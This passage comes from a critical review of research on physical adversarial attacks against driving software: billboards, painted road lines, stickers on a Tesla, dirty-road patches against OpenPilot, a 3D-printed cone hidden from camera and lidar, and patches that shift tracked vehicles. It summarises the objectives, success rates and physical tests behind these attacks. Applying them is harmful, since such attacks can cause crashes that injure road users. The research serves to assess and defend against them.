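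In digital tests, Kong and colleagues also altered every pixel of the scene with the "fast" method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced and Kurakin and colleagues had used for their printed images. This usually produced larger steering errors than PhysGAN did, but the "fast" method lost this advantage when confined to the sign. In one scene, the mean squared steering error it caused fell from 115.91 to 15.88, compared with 106.69 for PhysGAN.

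They then printed altered McDonald's and Apple Watch advertisements and filmed drives past them at 20 mph from 70 feet (21 metres) away. The original signs caused no error above 2.2° in the 20 frames analysed for each. With the altered McDonald's sign, the error stayed below 2.5° for the first nine frames and reached 19.17° in the last. With the altered Apple sign, it peaked at 13.63°. The 19.17° figure is the error in a single frame, although the paper's introduction gives it as an average. The average size of the error over all 20 frames was 4.8° for the McDonald's sign and 7.2° for the Apple sign.

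Kong and colleagues also adapted RP2, the stop sign method, to steering. Across three networks, the largest steering errors it caused in the physical tests were 6.5° to 7.9°, compared with 13.6° to 17.6° for PhysGAN. However, the attacker had an unusual advantage in the roadside test. The researchers had trained the DAVE-2 network on videos of the same approach past the original sign, whereas a manufacturer's network would have learned from other roads.

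### Why recorded video cannot show a crash

The tests on video were open-loop. A person drove the car, so the network's steering errors did not change the camera's view of the road or the billboard. The recordings therefore cannot show whether the network would have steered back or left the lane.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that a real test would need a self-driving car, which they did not have. To partly make up for this, they included training videos from routes slightly to the left and right, so that the billboard would also work from positions a misled car might reach. They still took their measurements from a car that a person drove down the middle.

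Kong and colleagues also tested the signs with a human driver in place of the car's steering system. The driver kept to 5 mph, treated each second as one frame and turned the wheel roughly as far as the network's calculated error indicated. The car reached the kerb after 10 seconds with the PhysGAN sign. It did not reach the kerb with any other sign, but strayed up to 1.09 metres from its line with the RP2 sign and up to 0.47 metres with the original advertisement.

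This was the closest either study came to showing a system-level effect, and it suggests that the errors could accumulate on a real road. But at 5 mph, a car covers about 22 metres in 10 seconds, roughly the whole length of the filmed approach. A person also had to apply the network's corrections to the wheel, once a second, and could do so only approximately. A car that updated its steering many times a second might have behaved quite differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later billboard method called DeepManeuver was tested only in a simulator.

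### Black lines in a simulator

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They chose black lines painted on the road because they wanted an attack that was simple to make, looked unsuspicious and caused an actual infraction. They argued that people would take the lines for skid marks or traces of roadworks, but did not test this on drivers.

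The attacks mainly targeted a driving model by Codevilla and colleagues, which used a single camera and had a separate output branch for each navigation command. The simulator counted an infraction whenever the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something. In the first experiments, the car followed its lane around a left bend, around a right bend and along a straight road, with no junctions in view.

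Boloor and colleagues could not use the model's gradients directly, because the effect of a line depended on the whole drive. Every candidate pattern needed its own simulated run of 20 to 40 seconds. Trying every combination of position and angle on a coarse grid would take about 375 runs for one line, 1,440 for two parallel lines and 12,960 for two lines at independent angles.

Grid searches with one line or two parallel lines already produced infractions, especially in right turns. Some patterns also caused infractions with a second model, which was easier to attack and had been trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards in the simulator instead of examples from human drivers.

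For the larger search, they used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good solutions when each trial is expensive. It begins with trials at random, in this case 400. From the results it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of any untried pattern δ and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

$$u(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; f(\delta) - y_{max})\big]$$

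Here *f*(δ) is the unknown score of the pattern, and *y<sub>max</sub>* is the best score so far. A pattern can rank highly because its estimated score is good, or because the estimate is so uncertain that the true score might be good. The simulator runs the chosen pattern, and the result is added to the statistical model before the next pattern is chosen. Boloor and colleagues repeated this 600 times after the random phase. In all three scenarios, this method found more successful attacks than either random or grid search did in the same number of runs.

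### Three ways to score an attack

The search needs a score that rises gradually as a pattern gets better. An infraction either happens or does not, so a search that counted only infractions would get no sign that it was close to one. Boloor and colleagues compared three substitutes, where θ<sub>i</sub> is the steering in frame *i* with the lines on the road and θ<sub>i</sub>⁰ is the steering in the same frame of a run without them:

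- The sum of steering angles, Σ θ<sub>i</sub>. Steering to the right is positive and to the left negative, so a very high total should mean that the car has veered right, and a very low one that it has veered left.
- The absolute steering difference, Σ |θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>⁰|. This adds up the size of every change in steering and ignores its direction.
- Path deviation, which compares the car's position in each frame with its position in the same frame of the run without lines, and combines the distances into one number.

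The table shows how the 600 optimised runs ended for each objective. A run can appear in several infraction columns, since a car may cross the opposite lane, leave the road and then hit something.

| Scenario and objective | No infraction | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, steering sum | 18.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Left turn, absolute difference | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
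| Left turn, path deviation | 64.6% | 35.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road, steering sum | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road, absolute difference | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Straight road, path deviation | 23.8% | 76.2% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Right turn, steering sum | 72.2% | 24.5% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| Right turn, absolute difference | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Right turn, path deviation | 57.2% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 24.0% |

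The absolute difference objective caused the most infractions in every scenario, although it barely beat path deviation on the straight road. Right turns were the most dangerous. With the best objective, nearly all of them ended in a collision, and none of the left turns did.

Each run tested a pattern chosen by the optimiser, which returned to the areas where earlier patterns had scored well. A figure of 95.2% therefore means that nearly all the patterns the search tried caused collisions. It is not the probability that one particular pair of lines would make a car crash, because Boloor and colleagues did not repeat a fixed pattern hundreds of times. The percentages are useful for comparing the three objectives, but they are a poor estimate of risk on a road.

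To find out why right turns were so vulnerable, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the parts of the image that caused them. In a normal right turn, the responses came from the double yellow line in the middle of the road, and the steering was +0.58. With two black lines on the road, the strongest responses came from those lines, and the steering changed to −0.18. In a normal left turn, the network responded to the kerb and steered at −0.24. The researchers suspected that the network had treated the painted lines as a kerb and steered away from them. They examined only one frame of each kind, so this is a plausible explanation of one case.

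### Why the steering sum failed

Maximising how far the car steered right, the obvious objective for making it veer right, produced an infraction in only 1% of runs on the straight road, even though attacks using the other two objectives found damaging patterns.

The model had learned to return to its lane because its developers randomly shifted the car's starting position during training. Suppose a line makes the car steer 0.2 to the right for ten frames, and the model then steers 0.2 to the left for ten frames to get back. The steering sum is zero, the same as if the car had driven straight, but the car may have crossed into another lane in the meantime. The absolute difference for the same drive is 20 × 0.2 = 4, which gives the optimiser a signal to follow. With the steering sum, a harmful pattern and a harmless one can get almost the same score, so the score cannot guide the search towards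 the harmful one.

A second problem appeared in the left turn, where a successful attack changed the throttle as well as the steering. The car sped up and got further along the bend than it would have without the lines, so its total steering again looked much like that of an unsuccessful attack. Attacks using the steering sum still caused infractions in 81.8% of runs in this scenario, compared with 35.4% for path deviation. Path deviation may have done worse because it compares positions frame by frame, so a car that merely goes faster scores highly while staying in its lane. Boloor and colleagues did not investigate this.

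Recovery also affects how to interpret the billboard results. Zhou and colleagues averaged signed steering errors, so that left and right errors offset each other, much as they do in the steering sum. That worked on recorded video because the car could not respond to its mistakes. When a car can respond, a large error in one direction may lead to a correction in the other, and neither the average nor the largest error is enough to determine where the car ends up.

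Using the absolute difference means the attacker can no longer choose which way the car will veer. All the results come from a simulator, with simulated light, tyres and paint. The search also needed hundreds of runs with the victim's own driving model.

### A different turn at one junction

After trying to cause crashes, Boloor and colleagues tested whether painted lines could make the car take a turn of the attacker's choice at a junction. They called this hijacking. An attack succeeded only if the car took that turn instead of the one it had been told to take and committed no infraction. A car that left its route by mounting the pavement counted as a failure.

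First they recorded the car's steering at a junction with its original command, for example "right". They changed the command to the attacker's choice, for example "straight", and recorded the steering again. Then they restored the original command and searched for lines that made the car steer as it had in the second recording:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i} \lvert \theta_i - \theta_i^{target} \rvert$$

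Here θ<sub>i</sub><sup>target</sup> is the steering from the second recording. The aim was now to minimize the absolute difference from that specific drive, rather than to find any steering unlike the normal drive, as in the earlier search.

The version of CARLA they used had no four-way junctions, so the tests took place at a three-way junction. Each approach offers two exits, which makes six possible changes of turn:

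| Original turn | Attacker's turn | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight on | 25.9% |
| Left | Straight on | 23.7% |
| Straight on | Right | 14.8% |
| Left | Right | 14.3% |
| Right | Left | 1.4% |
| Straight on | Left | 0% |

Five of the six changes succeeded at least once. Preventing a turn was easier than causing one, and making the car turn left was hardest. The paper's example of hijacking, a car turning left instead of right, happened in only 1.4% of runs.

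Like the infraction rates, these percentages are shares of the runs made during the search. Each run tried a candidate pattern, and in 25.9% of them the pattern made the car go straight on cleanly when it should have turned right. The paper does not state how many runs there were for each change, so the 0% could mean that no suitable pattern exists or that the search was too short. The percentages also do not show how reliably the best pattern would work on a second or third car.

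The result is still striking for a model of this design, because the navigation command selected the correct output branch throughout. The lines changed the description of the road that the branch received, which was enough to make the right-turn branch steer straight ahead.

Boloor and colleagues ran a separate search for each original turn, so an attacker would need to know in advance which way the car was meant to go. The test also ended after one junction, and a car that misses a turn can usually still reach its destination by another road. Sun and colleagues studied hijacking over several junctions in 2026.

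## Road-surface attacks that push a car out of its lane, 2019–2021

The black lines that Boloor and colleagues tested in a simulator misled an end-to-end model. Most cars on sale at the time steered differently, first detecting the lane lines and then working out the steering in separate steps. Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota, Volvo and others used this design for automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. To move the car, an attacker therefore has to change the position or shape of the lane that the software detects. Researchers did this with stickers and printed patterns on the road surface.

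### From lane lines to steering

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, divide lane centring into three steps:

1. Lane detection crops the camera frame to the road surface. A neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines, and the software fits a smooth curve through each set of points.
2. Lateral control calculates a desired path, usually halfway between the two curves, and the steering angle that would keep the car on it.
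3. Actuation turns the steering towards that angle, a little at a time.

Their test system was OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners of more than 80 car models can add by mounting a dashcam. OpenPilot detects lane lines 20 times a second and adjusts the steering 100 times a second, by at most 0.25° each time. Its network uses information from the previous frame because lane lines rarely change much between frames.

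The next frame shows the result of the steering. If a gust of wind pushes the car to the right, the lane appears further to the left in the image, so the desired path bends left and the car steers back. The same correction works against an attacker. If a pattern misleads the detector only briefly, the car develops a small error, which it starts to correct at the next frame the detector reads correctly.

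### How quickly a car reaches the line

Suppose a car is travelling at 29 metres a second (65 mph) and points 2° away from the direction of the lane. Its sideways speed is:

$$29 \times \sin 2^\circ \approx 1.0 \text{ metres per second}$$

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of free space on each side. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, its wheels reach the line in about 0.9 seconds. The car moves only 5 centimetres sideways in the 50 milliseconds between two frames, so the software has about 18 chances to detect the error before the car reaches the line. The attack therefore has to keep working for most of that time.

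The car also needs time to turn by 2°. Even if one altered frame made OpenPilot command a 90° steering angle, the actuation limit would let the angle change by only 1.25° before the next frame. Sato and colleagues calculate that this would move a car at 45 mph about 0.3 millimetres sideways.

When every frame pushes the steering in the same direction, these small changes build up. A simple model of a car's motion gives the sideways distance *y* after a time *t*:

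$$y \approx \frac{v^2\, r\, t^3}{6L}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *r* is the rate at which the front wheels turn, and *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles. The formula applies to small angles and ignores tyre slip. The distance the car moves grows with the cube of time, so an attack that lasts twice as long moves it eight times as far.

### Small stickers and a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese group that had broken into Tesla's software in earlier projects, carried out the first road-surface attack on a production car. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on lane detection in a Model S with software version 2018.6.1. One was meant to hide a real lane line and the other to create a false one.

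The researchers found it difficult to hide a lane line. They used an optimiser to alter the area around the left line in images from the car's camera. Heavy changes made the line disappear from the detector's output, while with lighter changes the detector found it almost as well as before. They then put patches around a real line, and the left lane disappeared from the car's dashboard display. But even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them. They suspected the network performed so well because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

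A detector that can recognise a lane from a few worn fragments might also find one in a few stray marks. The group tested this by adding three tiny squares to a camera image, and the detector reported a lane with high confidence. They then placed small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove towards them with Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, switched on. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and did not follow the real lane on the far side. In the middle of the intersection, it mistook the left line of its proper lane for the right line of a lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

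The stickers had a system-level effect on a real car, which the sign and billboard studies of the time had not achieved. They needed no access to the car's software, although the researchers had used such access to study the detector. However, Tencent Keen Security Lab does not report the number of attempts, the speed or a success rate. The road also had no lane lines where the attack took place, so no real markings could counteract the stickers.

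Tesla told the researchers that the lane attack was not a real-world concern, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Calls Hackers' Findings of Tesla Autopilot Flaws 'Solid Work'* (2019). It had already fixed a separate flaw that let them steer the car remotely with a gamepad. Electrek reported that Tesla dismissed the lane attack because a driver can override Autopilot. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* similarly noted that odd markings are common around roadworks and are a good reason to pay attention. But if such markings are common, a car could also encounter a misleading one without any attacker.

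Jing and colleagues, some of them from the Tencent lab, developed the false-lane attack further in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021). The target was Autopilot's lane detection while the car steers itself, according to lecture slides from KAIST, a South Korean university. The researchers reverse-engineered the car's firmware, then used optimisation to find markings that the detector would accept as a lane. They attributed the weakness to the detector being too sensitive to subtle stickers. This supports the 2019 explanation that making a detector robust to worn lines can also make it accept false ones.

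### A race against the driver

Tesla's argument depends on the driver having enough time to intervene. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car over a lane line in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. They also attacked roads with ordinary lane lines, where lane centring is meant to work.

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to see and recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance uses 3 seconds. These figures describe braking, but Sato and colleagues considered them suitable for a driver whose car is steering itself. They also cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working properly.

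An attack succeeded if it made the car touch or cross a lane line, so the distance the car had to move depended on the width of the lane. A Toyota RAV4 is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors, which leaves 0.735 metres on each side in a 3.6-metre highway lane and 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre local lane. A car that has just touched a line can still return to its lane if nothing is in the way, so this measure does not show how often a driver could prevent a collision.

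The researchers designed a printed patch that resembled a dirty road repair, to influence the car without removing the real lane lines. They allowed only grey markings, kept them darker than the real lines and redrew those lines wherever the patch covered them. A human driver could still see the correct lane. They assumed a white-box attacker who also had a recording from the same road.

### Optimising a pattern while the car moves

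In lane centring, an attack changes the camera's later viewpoints, whereas expectation over transformation treats viewpoints as independent of the attack. Once a patch has made the car steer left, the camera sees the rest of the patch from further left and at a different angle. The later part of the patch must work from that new position, which depends on how well the earlier part worked.

Testing every version of the pattern with a real car would have taken far too long, because the optimiser needs thousands of small adjustments. Sato and colleagues instead started from a recording of a normal drive and repeated the following calculation for each frame:

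1. They converted the frame to a view from above and inserted the patch at its fixed place on the road.
2. They shifted and rotated this view to match the position that the misled car would have reached, then converted it back to a camera image.
3. They ran OpenPilot on the new image to obtain a steering angle.
4. A motion model used that angle to calculate the car's position at the next frame.

Unlike the billboard studies, this gave an approximate closed-loop test from recorded video.

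The optimiser also needed a measure of progress. It could not simply maximise the final steering angle, because the steering controller contains steps through which it cannot calculate a gradient. The researchers therefore targeted the desired path, which the software calculates just before the steering. In slightly simplified notation, they minimised:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\pm\sum_{d}\rho_t'(d) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \Omega(X_t)\rVert_p\Big)$$

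In this formula:

- *ρ<sub>t</sub>*(*d*) is the sideways position of the desired path at a distance *d* ahead of the car in frame *t*, and *ρ<sub>t</sub>′*(*d*) is its slope there.
- The sign before the slopes determines whether the optimiser bends the path to the left or to the right.
- *X<sub>t</sub>* is the image in frame *t*, and Ω picks out the part that contains the patch.
- The last term penalises strong markings, with λ as its weight.

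On a straight road, the normal path has a slope close to zero at every point. If the slopes all become positive, the path curves to one side and the controller follows it. The sum of the slopes over all frames is higher for a pattern that keeps bending the path as the car moves. Unlike the steering sum that failed in Boloor and colleagues' simulator study, this score pushes each frame's path in the chosen direction, so the attacker can decide which way the car leaves its lane.

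### Results on recorded drives

*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a short preliminary paper, reported the first results. Its summary says the car left its lane in "as short as 1.3 seconds", but this was the slowest of three results: 0.9 seconds at 78 mph, 1.0 seconds at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds in a simulated scene at 45 mph. These times fit the formula for sideways movement, which predicts that a car at 45 mph should take about 1.45 times as long as one at 78 mph to move the same distance sideways. Three rounded results are little evidence, but they suggest that the limit on how fast the steering can turn largely determined the timing.

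For the final paper, the researchers selected 40 ten-second clips from Californian driving data, half from highways and half from local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to push the car left and once to push it right, and computed a separate patch for each of the 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. The faintest patterns succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, taking 0.903 seconds on average. Two stronger versions succeeded every time, in just under 0.89 seconds.

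Sato and colleagues also compared their patch with two simpler attacks that covered the same area. One used the same path-bending objective but optimised the pattern for random changes to a single frame, without modelling the car's response. The other was a straight white line, similar in principle to the Tencent stickers, in the best position that an exhaustive search could find. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

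| Length of altered area | Dirty-road patch | Single-frame pattern | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

On roads with real lane lines, a short false line had almost no effect on OpenPilot. The Tencent stickers covered less than 5 metres, so they probably worked in large part because the intersection was unmarked. The table also supports modelling the car's movement, though the single-frame pattern was a fairly weak comparison. A pattern averaged over the whole approach might have done better, even without a model of the steering.

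In these scenarios, the researchers used the same simplified model of the car to design the patches and to test them, so the tests might not have revealed errors in how the model predicted the car's motion. To check this, they added random errors to the car's position at every control step. The attack still succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the car was on average a metre from the position the patch had been designed for. It also succeeded in at least 88% when the car began near the edge of its lane.

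The attack was less reliable when the attacker had the wrong version of the software. The researchers computed patches for three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector and tried each patch on the other two, where it succeeded 63% of the time on average. They could not test the patches on Tesla's or General Motors' systems, whose code is not public.

### A miniature road, a simulator and a Camry

Laying a full-sized patch on a public road would have endangered other drivers, so the researchers split the physical test into parts. To test whether the pattern survived printing, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and mounted the real OpenPilot camera on a tripod above it. The software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left for the printed patch, compared with 23.4° to the left for the digital version. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9° to the right.

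The printed pattern produced steering angles between 20° and 26° to the left from 45 camera positions and under 12 lighting conditions. The brightest condition was 1,210 lux, about the same as midday under an overcast sky and far below bright sunlight, which exceeds 100,000 lux. The camera was stationary, so the test showed that it could pick up the pattern but not that a moving car would follow it.

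The second part used LGSVL, a driving simulator with its own model of the car, tyres and road, so this closed-loop test did not rely on the simplified motion model. The patch was 70 metres long, nearly twice as long as the longest one used on the recorded drives. Sato and colleagues placed a concrete barrier beside a highway lane and an oncoming truck on a local road, and started the car from 18 positions in each scene. The car hit the barrier or the truck in every run. The average success time was 0.97 seconds on the highway at 65 mph and 1.36 seconds on the local road at 45 mph. Without the patch, the car stayed within about 2 centimetres of its normal line.

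The simulator did not include other safety functions found in many cars, such as automatic emergency braking. For the third part, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph on a quiet dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. To see whether the rest of the car would prevent a collision, they replaced the lane detector's output with false lanes recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road.

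The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials with the false lanes and in none of the ten without them. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the lane detector that the attack had misled. The forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brakes never engaged. The researchers suspected that Toyota had set the brakes to act only when a collision was extremely likely, to avoid false alarms. The trials cover one car, one speed and one kind of obstacle, so they are weaker evidence about emergency braking in general.

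Together, the tests covered each step from a printed pattern to a collision, but no single test covered all of them. Nobody drove a real car over a full-sized patch. Sato and colleagues acknowledged this, citing safety and the lack of a private test track.

They also tested five defences that alter the camera image before the network processes it, for example by blurring or compressing it. When they adjusted the defences so that the car still drove correctly in every normal scenario, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. A separate source of lane information, such as a detailed map or a laser scanner, could reveal that the detected lane was false. Driver-assistance systems of the time generally used neither for lane centring.

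### Would a driver step in?

A driver might see the patch early enough to take over before it affects the car. Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online to test this, most of whom had used some form of lane centring. Participants saw images of the driver's view at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and said whether they would take control.

With the most visible pattern, fewer than 20% of participants would have taken over at 2.5 seconds or earlier, and fewer than 25% at 1 second. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% would have taken over at 2.5 seconds, about the same as for a clean road repair. However, the researchers accepted only people who said they would leave lane centring on when the road had no patch, which excluded the most cautious drivers. Participants also responded to still pictures rather than in a moving car.

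In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 American car owners about altered stop signs and the dirty-road patch. Participants noticed that the altered road looked different from the clean one, but their average rating of whether a self-driving car would detect the lane was still above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. They were more confident that the car could handle the dirty road than the altered stop sign.

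Forty-three of the participants then watched a simulator video in which the patch made a car swerve into an oncoming truck. About 65% blamed a fault or confusion in the driving software, and 56% mentioned the condition of the road. Several thought the patch was ice. They generally did not believe someone had caused the crash deliberately. They said they would have taken over in this situation, but they had already seen the collision when they said so.

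When asked what would help them take over safely, 34 of the 43 wanted an alert. The Camry trials show why such an alert may be hard to provide. A warning that relies on the misled lane detector does not sound, and one that waits for an obstacle may come too late. A useful alert would need independent evidence that the detected lane was wrong.

The surveys make it likely that many drivers would see the patch without recognising it as a danger. Neither survey measured reaction times, so they do not show how quickly a driver with both hands on the wheel would resist an unexpected turn, and Tesla's argument depends on that. Zhang and colleagues also asked people to imagine a more automated car that requests help when needed, whereas drivers using lane centring are expected to supervise it all the time.

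### After the patch leaves the camera's view

A road-surface attack affects the car only while the altered surface is in its camera's view. In the tests on recorded drives, the patch began 7 metres ahead of the car and was at most 36 metres long. At 65 mph, the car would pass the end of the longest patch in about 1.5 seconds. The detector would then be processing images of ordinary road again, though information carried over from earlier frames might briefly prolong the error.

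The departure is temporary in that lane centring can start to correct the car's heading as soon as it detects the real lines, if the car still has room. In the simulator runs, cars that started near the edge of the lane made this kind of correction before the patch took effect, first moving back towards the middle. After a departure, however, the car might settle into the neighbouring lane, because the software follows whatever lane it detects around the car.

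The physical consequences can last much longer than the false detection. In the simulator, the highway car bounced off the barrier, while the car on the local road hit the truck head-on and both vehicles stopped. If a car misses every obstacle and returns to its lane, the patch no longer affects where it goes. Lane centring does not choose the route, so the driver can continue to the same destination.

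## Hidden obstacles, projected phantoms and false traffic lights, 2020–2025

A road-surface attack moves the car by shifting the lane its software detects. Other attacks instead change the software's record of the obstacles and traffic lights ahead, which the planner uses to decide whether to brake.

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers used printed objects, patches, screens, projectors and lasers to make driving systems miss or misplace real obstacles, detect false ones and misidentify the colour of traffic lights. Some of these systems also had a second type of sensor, which manufacturers expected to catch the camera's mistakes.

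### One object that escapes two sensors

Many self-driving cars carry lidar, a sensor that uses reflected laser pulses to measure distances and build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Software then combines the camera's detections with the lidar's, a process called sensor fusion. A sticker that misleads the camera changes an object's colour but not its shape, so the lidar should still detect the object. The fused result can be right as long as one of the sensors is.

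Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that would escape both sensors. They altered its shape, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Starting from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, they moved points on its surface until it looked slightly dented or worn. In simplified notation, they solved:

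$$\min_{S^a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S^a, S)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S^a, S) \le \epsilon$$

*S* is the ordinary object and *S<sup>a</sup>* the altered one. As in expectation over transformation, *T* is a range of positions and rotations. The loss 𝓛<sub>a</sub> is the sum of the camera network's and the lidar network's confidence in detecting the object, so it falls only as the object becomes harder to detect. 𝓛<sub>r</sub>, weighted by λ, is lower for smooth surfaces that a 3D printer can produce. ε limits how far any point on the surface can move.

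The lidar network made this optimisation difficult. Its software divides the space around the car into small cells and calculates features such as the number of points in each. A tiny change in shape usually moves no point into a different cell, so the counts stay the same and give the optimiser no indication of progress. Cao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundary of each cell with a steep but smooth one. Their method then produced a successful cone in all 100 test scenes. A genetic algorithm, which tries many variants without using gradients, succeeded in 9%, and random dents of similar size in 8%.

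The scenes were single frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The researchers digitally inserted each object 7 metres ahead of the car, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. They tested four pairs of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and counted a success only when both networks in a pair missed the object. The attack succeeded in every scene with the altered cone and a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with a child's toy car. The networks had detected the ordinary versions in every scene. The alterations moved no surface point more than 2 centimetres along any axis. With a limit of half a centimetre, the attack still succeeded with the cone in 76% of scenes.

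The cone also succeeded in more than 95% of cases at distances from 5 to 35 metres. However, the sampled positions were all within 10 centimetres of the centre of the car's path, so these figures apply to a car driving almost straight at the cone.

### Printed objects and simulated crashes

Early in their project, Cao and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around a 3D-printed cube, 75 centimetres on each side, on a quiet road. Apollo's lidar network missed the cube in 107 of 108 frames but detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The researchers then lost access to the car and could not run a matching test with a camera. They also never drove a complete system towards a printed cone.

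Instead, they printed a cone at less than one-sixth of its full size and placed it on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a smaller lidar. The two Apollo networks both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the ordinary cone was found at 19. This was the only physical test of both sensors together. The positions corresponded to about 3 to 3.5 metres in front of a real car, too close for a car at 25 mph to stop. The test therefore does not show that a printed cone would stay hidden earlier in the approach, when detecting it could still prevent a crash.

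In a closed-loop test in the LGSVL simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards the altered cone on a single-lane road. The car crashed in all 100 runs with the altered cone and stopped in all 100 with an ordinary one. Both sensors missed the altered cone in every frame. The runs used the same cone, road and speed, and differed only slightly because of the simulator's timing. The 100% collision rate therefore shows that the attack was consistent under those conditions, but it is not an estimate for other roads or real sensors.

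A car that hits a normal plastic cone suffers little damage, so the scenario assumes that the attacker has made the object heavy or put something harmful behind it. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

### What the second sensor adds

Two sensors are much safer than one if they fail independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle in 5% of frames and their errors are unrelated, both miss it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of frames. This calculation does not apply to an object designed to make both sensors miss it. Cao and colleagues showed that a single shape could do this, so a second sensor does not by itself rule out a hidden obstacle.

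Combining camera and lidar makes the attack harder. The attacker had to know both networks in full, print a three-dimensional object and place it in the car's path. Objects designed for one pair of networks escaped detection by other pairs about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need the exact version a car uses, but all the networks came from two open-source systems. In both systems, hand-written rules combine the results of separate networks. The researchers did not test networks that combine camera and lidar data at an earlier stage, or cars that also use radar.

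They tested several defences. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the ordinary cone harder to detect, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69%. They also suggested adding cameras or lidars at other points on the car, since one shape would have to escape detection from several directions at once.

### A false position that the tracker carries forward

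An attacker who hides an object from the detector usually has to keep it hidden for most of the vehicle's approach, because a tracker does not delete an object after a few missed detections. The attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the object in the tracker's record and changing its recorded position. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2019 and tested it on digital images. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at the CCS security conference in 2025) did it with a printed patch on the back of a real car.

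The attack uses the tracker's normal way of following an object:

1. The detector draws a box around the car with the patch, and the tracker matches the box to that car's existing track.
2. Once the victim is within range, the patch makes the detector lose the correct box and draw a similar one slightly to the side.
3. The false box still overlaps the expected position, so the tracker matches it to the same track. It updates the car's position and calculates that the car is moving sideways.
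4. After a few frames, the track is so far from the real car that the correct box no longer matches it. The tracker keeps moving the old track in the false direction and handles the real car as a new object.

The size of the shift depends on how much overlap the tracker requires. It usually measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two boxes of equal size, with one shifted sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, this is:

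$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1 - s}{1 + s}$$

If the tracker required an overlap of 0.3, for example, an attacker could shift the false box by about 54% of its width, or almost a metre for a car 1.8 metres wide. Under the settings Jia and colleagues recommend, the tracker would take two seconds to delete the track. In that time, a false sideways speed of 1.5 metres a second would move the track another 3 metres.

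Ma and colleagues distinguish two attacks by the direction of the shift. In a move-out attack, the car with the patch is in the victim's path, but the false track places it at the roadside, so the planner does not brake and the victim hits the real car. In a move-in attack, the car with the patch is parked beside the road, and the false track places it in the victim's path, causing an emergency stop. A separate automatic braking system might still prevent some move-out collisions, but it cannot prevent the needless stop in a move-in attack.

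### Erasing one box and drawing another

The patch has to remove the correct box around the car and create a false one, and the method of Jia and colleagues combined these goals in one weighted sum. Ma and colleagues found that no weight they tried worked well. The detector lost the car if the false box had too little weight, and kept the correct box or drew several if it had too much. Their own method first adjusts the detector's confidence scores until the false box has replaced the correct one, then refines the false box's position and shape.

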